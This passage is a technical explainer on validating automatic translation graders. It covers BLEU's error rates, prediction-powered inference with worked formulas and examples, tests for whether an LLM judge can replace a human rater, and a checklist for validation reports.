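No threshold works well against both false acceptances and false rejections. If the team required a gap large enough to avoid most false acceptances, it would reject most real improvements, and to avoid most false rejections it would have to accept gaps that aren't significant on BLEU. Papers typically report gains of 1 to 2 BLEU points, and Mathur and colleagues found that gaps of this size matched a real improvement only about half the time.

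These counts may somewhat overstate BLEU's errors, because some of the false acceptances could be small improvements that the ratings were too noisy to confirm.

Checking with a second grader is of limited help because graders often make the same errors. Mathur and colleagues compared the errors of five graders: BLEU, chrF, YiSi-1, a trained grader called ESIM, and TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference. All five shared more than half of each grader's errors. The errors of BLEU and TER overlapped by 80%. chrF, YiSi-1 and ESIM made fewer errors than BLEU, and the differences they missed were smaller.

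### Prediction-powered inference

The second option is to collect human ratings for A and B themselves. The usual objection is cost, and prediction-powered inference (PPI) reduces it by combining a few human ratings with many grader scores. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapted it to comparing translation systems. It works like this:

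1. Run both systems on all the items, and run the grader on all the outputs.
2. Pick some of the items at random and have people rate both systems' outputs for them.
3. On those rated items, measure how far the grader's gap between A and B differs from the human gap.
4. Take the grader's gap on the unrated items and subtract that error.

Suppose people rate 100 of 1,000 items. On the 900 unrated items, the grader puts A ahead by 8 points on average. On the 100 rated items, it puts A ahead by 9 points, but people put A ahead by only 3. The grader therefore overstates A's lead by 6 points, and the corrected estimate is 8 − 6 = 2 points.

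In general, let $h_j$ be A's human score minus B's on item $j$, and let $g_j$ be the same difference in grader scores. With $L$ rated items and $U$ unrated ones, the estimate of A's true lead is

$$\hat\delta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unrated}} g_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{rated}} (h_j - \lambda g_j).$$

The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the grader counts. At 0, the formula uses only the human ratings, and at 1 it gives the calculation above. The formula also has a simpler form. With a bar for an average,

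$$\hat\delta = \bar h_{\text{rated}} + \lambda\,(\bar g_{\text{unrated}} - \bar g_{\text{rated}}).$$

The grader's bias therefore cancels out. If the grader gives A an undeserved 50 points on every item, both grader averages rise by 50 and the difference between them stays the same. The grader contributes only information about whether the rated items happened to be unusually good or bad for A. In the example they were slightly too good, because the grader gave A a 9-point lead on those items and an 8-point lead elsewhere.

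### The best weight

The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, so the best choice is the one that makes it least noisy. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\delta) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(h)}{L} - \frac{2\lambda}{L}\mathrm{Cov}(h,g) + \lambda^2\left(\frac{1}{L}+\frac{1}{U}\right)\mathrm{Var}(g).$$

This is a parabola in $\lambda$. Setting its slope to zero gives the best weight, and putting that weight back into the formula gives the smallest variance:

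$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,g)}{(1+L/U)\,\mathrm{Var}(g)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\delta) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(h)}{L} - \frac{U\,\mathrm{Cov}(h,g)^2}{L(L+U)\,\mathrm{Var}(g)}.$$

The first term of the smallest variance is the variance from the human ratings alone, and the second is the reduction from adding the grader. If the grader's differences are unrelated to the human ones, the best weight is 0, so the grader doesn't make the estimate worse. The weight also converts between scales, so a grader that scores from 0 to 1 can be used with human ratings from 0 to 100.

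Suppose the human differences in the example have a standard deviation of 20 points, the grader's have a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The covariance is then 0.5 × 20 × 10 = 100, and the best weight is 100/(1.11 × 100) = 0.9. The estimate becomes 3 + 0.9 × (8 − 9) = 2.1 points. Its variance is 4 − 0.9 = 3.1, compared with 4 for the human ratings alone.

| Method | Estimated lead of A | 95% confidence interval |
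|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, 1,000 items | 8.1 | 7.5 to 8.7 |
| Human ratings alone, 100 items | 3.0 | −0.9 to 6.9 |
| Both combined | 2.1 | −1.4 to 5.6 |

The grader alone gives a narrow interval that is almost certainly wrong, and a team that looked only at the grader would have confidently released A. The combined interval is about 12% narrower than the interval from human ratings alone, but it still doesn't show that A is better.

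Tests on real data gave a similar result. Gao, Sicilia and Shi took six sets of WMT translations with full human ratings, hid most of the ratings, and checked how often each method's 95% interval contained the difference in the full data. Intervals from the LLM grader GEMBA alone contained it about 30% of the time, while intervals that combined GEMBA with human ratings contained it close to 95% of the time.

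### How many ratings a grader saves

Dividing the grader's reduction in variance by the variance from human ratings alone gives a simple result:

$$\frac{U\,\mathrm{Cov}(h,g)^2}{(L+U)\,\mathrm{Var}(g)\,\mathrm{Var}(h)} = \frac{U}{L+U}\,r^2 \approx r^2 \quad \text{when } U \text{ is much larger than } L.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the human and grader score differences for the two systems. Because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of ratings, this share is also the share of human ratings saved. In the example it is 0.9 × 0.25, or 22.5%. Without the grader, the team would have needed about 129 rated items instead of 100 for the same precision.

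The fraction of ratings saved is the square of the correlation, $r^2$, so a correlation of 0.3 saves 9% of the ratings, 0.5 saves 25%, and saving half requires a correlation of 0.71. Noise in the ratings also limits the saving. By the attenuation formula, $r^2$ can't exceed the reliability of the human score differences, so if that reliability is 0.4, even a perfect grader saves at most 40%.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi average $r^2$ over all pairs of systems in each dataset and call the result the prediction-powered saving ratio. The table shows the best grader on each dataset. The system-level column gives that grader's Pearson correlation with human ratings across system averages.

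| Dataset | Best grader | System-level correlation | Ratings saved | Saved by the best grader with a reference | Saved by BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 0.94 | 15.5% | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 0.95 | 13.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 0.94 | 9.3% | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 0.99 | 18.6% | 14.9% | 0.3% |
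| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 0.99 | 10.1% | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 0.92 | 12.4% | 12.4% | 4.3% |

Graders with system-level correlations above 0.9 reduced the number of human ratings needed by less than a fifth, because the reduction depends on how well a grader tracks differences between individual texts, not system averages. PPI is for teams that don't trust the system-level correlation enough to skip human ratings, and a 2022 grader reduced the number they needed by about 10 to 15%.

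Current graders should do better. In WMT's official 2026 results, Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 0.736 on pairwise difference Pearson, a closely related correlation of score differences. Squaring that gives an estimated saving of 54%, which is probably too optimistic because the measure pools all pairs of systems. On the older datasets, the best grader's actual saving was between about half and nearly all of the squared figure, so a rough guess for 2026 is a saving of between a quarter and a half.

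The design of the human evaluation can matter more than the grader. On the Chinese–English data, a human-only comparison would have had more than twice the variance if people had rated the two systems on different texts. Rating both systems on the same texts therefore saved over half of the ratings, while using the best grader saved 9%. On the English–Chinese data, rating the same texts saved only about 14%.

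### When the correction fails

PPI requires the rated items to be a random sample of the same population as the unrated ones. Suppose the grader overstates A's lead by 6 points on long texts and by 2 on short ones, but people rate only long texts. The correction would then subtract 6 points on all texts and understate A's lead. WMT's 2025 ratings would cause this problem, because the raters saw only the half of the texts with the most diverse translations.

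The team also needs enough rated items. In simulations with 20 rated items, Gao, Sicilia and Shi found that the standard test declared a difference between two equally good systems 7–12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. One reason is that the team has to estimate $\lambda$ and the variance from the same 20 items, which makes the result look more precise than it is. A permutation test, which here randomly swaps the two systems on each item, stayed close to 5%, but it assumes that the score differences are spread symmetrically around their average.

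The ratings correct only the comparison people made them for. If the team builds a system C, the grader may overrate C by a different amount, so people have to rate C's outputs too. The team can reuse its ratings of A if C answers the same items and the raters and instructions haven't changed.

The formula applies only when the system score is the average of the grader's scores for individual items, so it can't be used directly with corpus BLEU. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the Rogan–Gladen correction described earlier is an alternative. Neither method corrects a bias that the human raters share.

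### Tests of whether a grader can replace a person

Some teams want to stop collecting human ratings altogether. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test for deciding whether to do so. It requires at least three people to rate the same 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one person at a time. For each item, it compares how close the LLM's rating and that person's rating are to the other people's ratings. It then calculates the share of items on which the LLM is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the LLM. The LLM beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance $\varepsilon$, which reflects how much cheaper the LLM is. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of the people after a correction for running several tests.

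The result depends heavily on the allowance. Suppose the LLM is closer on 30 of 100 items, the person is closer on 30, and they tie on 40. Ties count for both, so both shares are 0.70. With an allowance of 0.15, the p-value is about 0.03 before the correction, so the LLM could win. With no allowance, the p-value is 0.50, and an LLM exactly as good as a person would almost never pass.

On nine of ten datasets, Calderon and colleagues found at least one LLM that passed with some prompt, but they tried six models and four prompting techniques, so there were many chances to pass on each dataset.

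Requiring the same people to rate every item rules out much crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test repeatedly resamples the items, draws at least three human ratings for each, and replaces one of them with the LLM's. The LLM passes if the replacement doesn't lower the raters' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) by more than a set margin. The default margin lets disagreement rise by 10%, so an alpha of 0.60 may fall to 0.56. In tests of 18 LLMs on 20 datasets, the LLM passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough.

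The margin grows as the human ratings get noisier. At an alpha of 0.20, the agreement may fall to 0.12. Omar and colleagues advise against running the test when alpha is below 0.20, because there is too little agreement among the raters for the LLM to preserve.

An LLM that passes either test is about as good as one more rater from the same pool, but it may still rank systems incorrectly. Suppose two people's scores for the same translation typically differ by 20 points, as in the English–Japanese ratings described earlier. Suppose also that an LLM behaves just like another rater, except that it adds 3 points to everything system A writes. Those 3 points barely change how close it is to the other raters, so it would probably pass. But it would rank A above a system that is really 2 points better, however many texts it scored. An LLM that fails may still reduce the number of human ratings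 needed for PPI.

| Question | Method | Human ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Do people usually notice a gap this large? | Threshold from past data | None for the new systems |
| How much better is A than B? | Prediction-powered inference | A random sample of items, with both systems rated |
| Is the LLM as good as one more rater? | Replacement test | Three or more ratings per item, on about 100 items |

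### What to put in a validation report

Many of the failures described so far would have been visible in a fuller report of the validation study. Such a report should contain:

- The exact grader: its version, prompt, number of runs and whether it reads a reference. This exposes a mismatch between the grader the team validated and the one it uses.
- Who the raters were, what they saw, how many rated each output and how well they agreed. A low correlation may reflect noisy ratings, and a high one may reflect raters who judged only fluency.
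- How the team chose the items and systems, with the spread of human scores and the correlation both with and without outliers. On the 2019 English–German data, this would have revealed that YiSi-2's 0.92 came from very bad outlier systems.
- The name of the coefficient and the way of grouping the scores, with results both within items and across systems. Pooled scores alone can hide a grader that only recognizes hard questions.
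- The result for a trivial grader, such as one that accepts every answer or never reads the source. Without it, 95% agreement can look impressive when 95% of the answers are correct.
- The average error for each system, or a confusion matrix for right-or-wrong verdicts. Errors that all go in one direction distort the headline figure, and errors that differ between systems can reverse a ranking.
- A confidence interval that allows for the number of systems as well as the number of items. A correlation of 0.99 looks less conclusive next to a sample size of five.
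- Which ratings the team used to choose the prompt, threshold or grader. If it used the same ones for the final test, the result is probably too high.
- A check of some references by a person, which can reveal that the grader penalizes correct answers because the reference is wrong or incomplete.
- Whether anyone tuned the systems on this grader or a similar one. If so, their scores probably overstate their quality.
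- The correlation between human and grader score differences for pairs of systems. A low value warns that the grader will save few ratings, even if its system-level correlation is excellent.
- The individual ratings and scores, so that other people can recompute the agreement for the systems and criteria they care about.
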